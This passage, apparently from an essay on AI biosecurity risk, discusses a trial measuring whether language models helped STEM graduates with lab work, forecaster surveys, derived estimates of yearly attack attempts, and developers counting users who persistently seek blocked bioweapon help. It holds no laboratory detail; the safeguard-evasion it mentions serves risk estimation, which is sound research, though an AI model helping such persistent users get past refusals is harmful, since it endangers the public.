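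These targets are much looser than 0.7%, but they apply only to STEM graduates with models from mid-2025. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A developer would have to repeat the trial with each much more capable model, and preferably with experienced biologists too.

Even a perfect trial would leave M unknown, because researchers cannot randomly assign a wish to start an epidemic. The participants answered advertisements for paid laboratory work and did not have to want to hurt anyone. The trial also does not show how long attackers would persist. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but they received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing. If STEM graduates attempt attacks at ten times the rate Righetti assumes, the target of 40% falls to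 4%, whatever the trial found.

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys before and after the trial show how new evidence affects people's estimates of the overall risk. Virologists did worst at predicting the results. About 5% of the people with language models succeeded, whereas the median forecast was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered both surveys lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the forecasts also covered a notably narrower range in the second survey.

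The experts' convergence on the overall risk after one good trial is weak evidence that anyone now knows more about M, because they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results. Someone who learns that most colleagues gave 0.2% may move towards that number without learning anything about terrorists. Twelve of the original 77 experts also did not return, which could have changed the spread.

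The forecasts give some indication of what the respondents believed about M. They gave a median risk of 0.3% a year if 5% of novices in a future trial succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of those with AI did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each additional percentage point of success added about 0.02 percentage points of risk. Dividing 0.02 by Righetti's figures for practical obstacles and the chance of an epidemic, 0.26 × 0.20, gives about 0.4 attempts a year. This calculation is not the Forecasting Research Institute's, and it assumes that greater success in the laboratory would not attract more attackers. The result is close to the 0.6 attempts a year that Righetti assumes for STEM graduates without AI help, but both figures rest on judgements about the same sparse record.

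Better evidence on M would have to come from observing attackers rather than volunteers. Police and intelligence agencies know of plots that never became public. Insurers have a financial reason to estimate how often attacks happen, and Mueller and Stewart calculate from 2009 premiums that insurers put the chance of a terrorist attack on a typical large property below 1 in 30,000 a year. But the US government was covering part of the insurers' risk, and the risk of damage to a building is a poor guide to the risk of an epidemic.

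AI developers could also use their own records to estimate the number of attackers. They could count the users who keep trying for weeks to get blocked help with a biological weapon, excluding paid testers and legitimate researchers as far as possible. The count would miss people who disguise their purpose or use another company's model, and it would include some who are only curious. Even so, knowing whether a developer sees none of these users or fifty would be useful for safeguards with a break-even number of two attempts a year.
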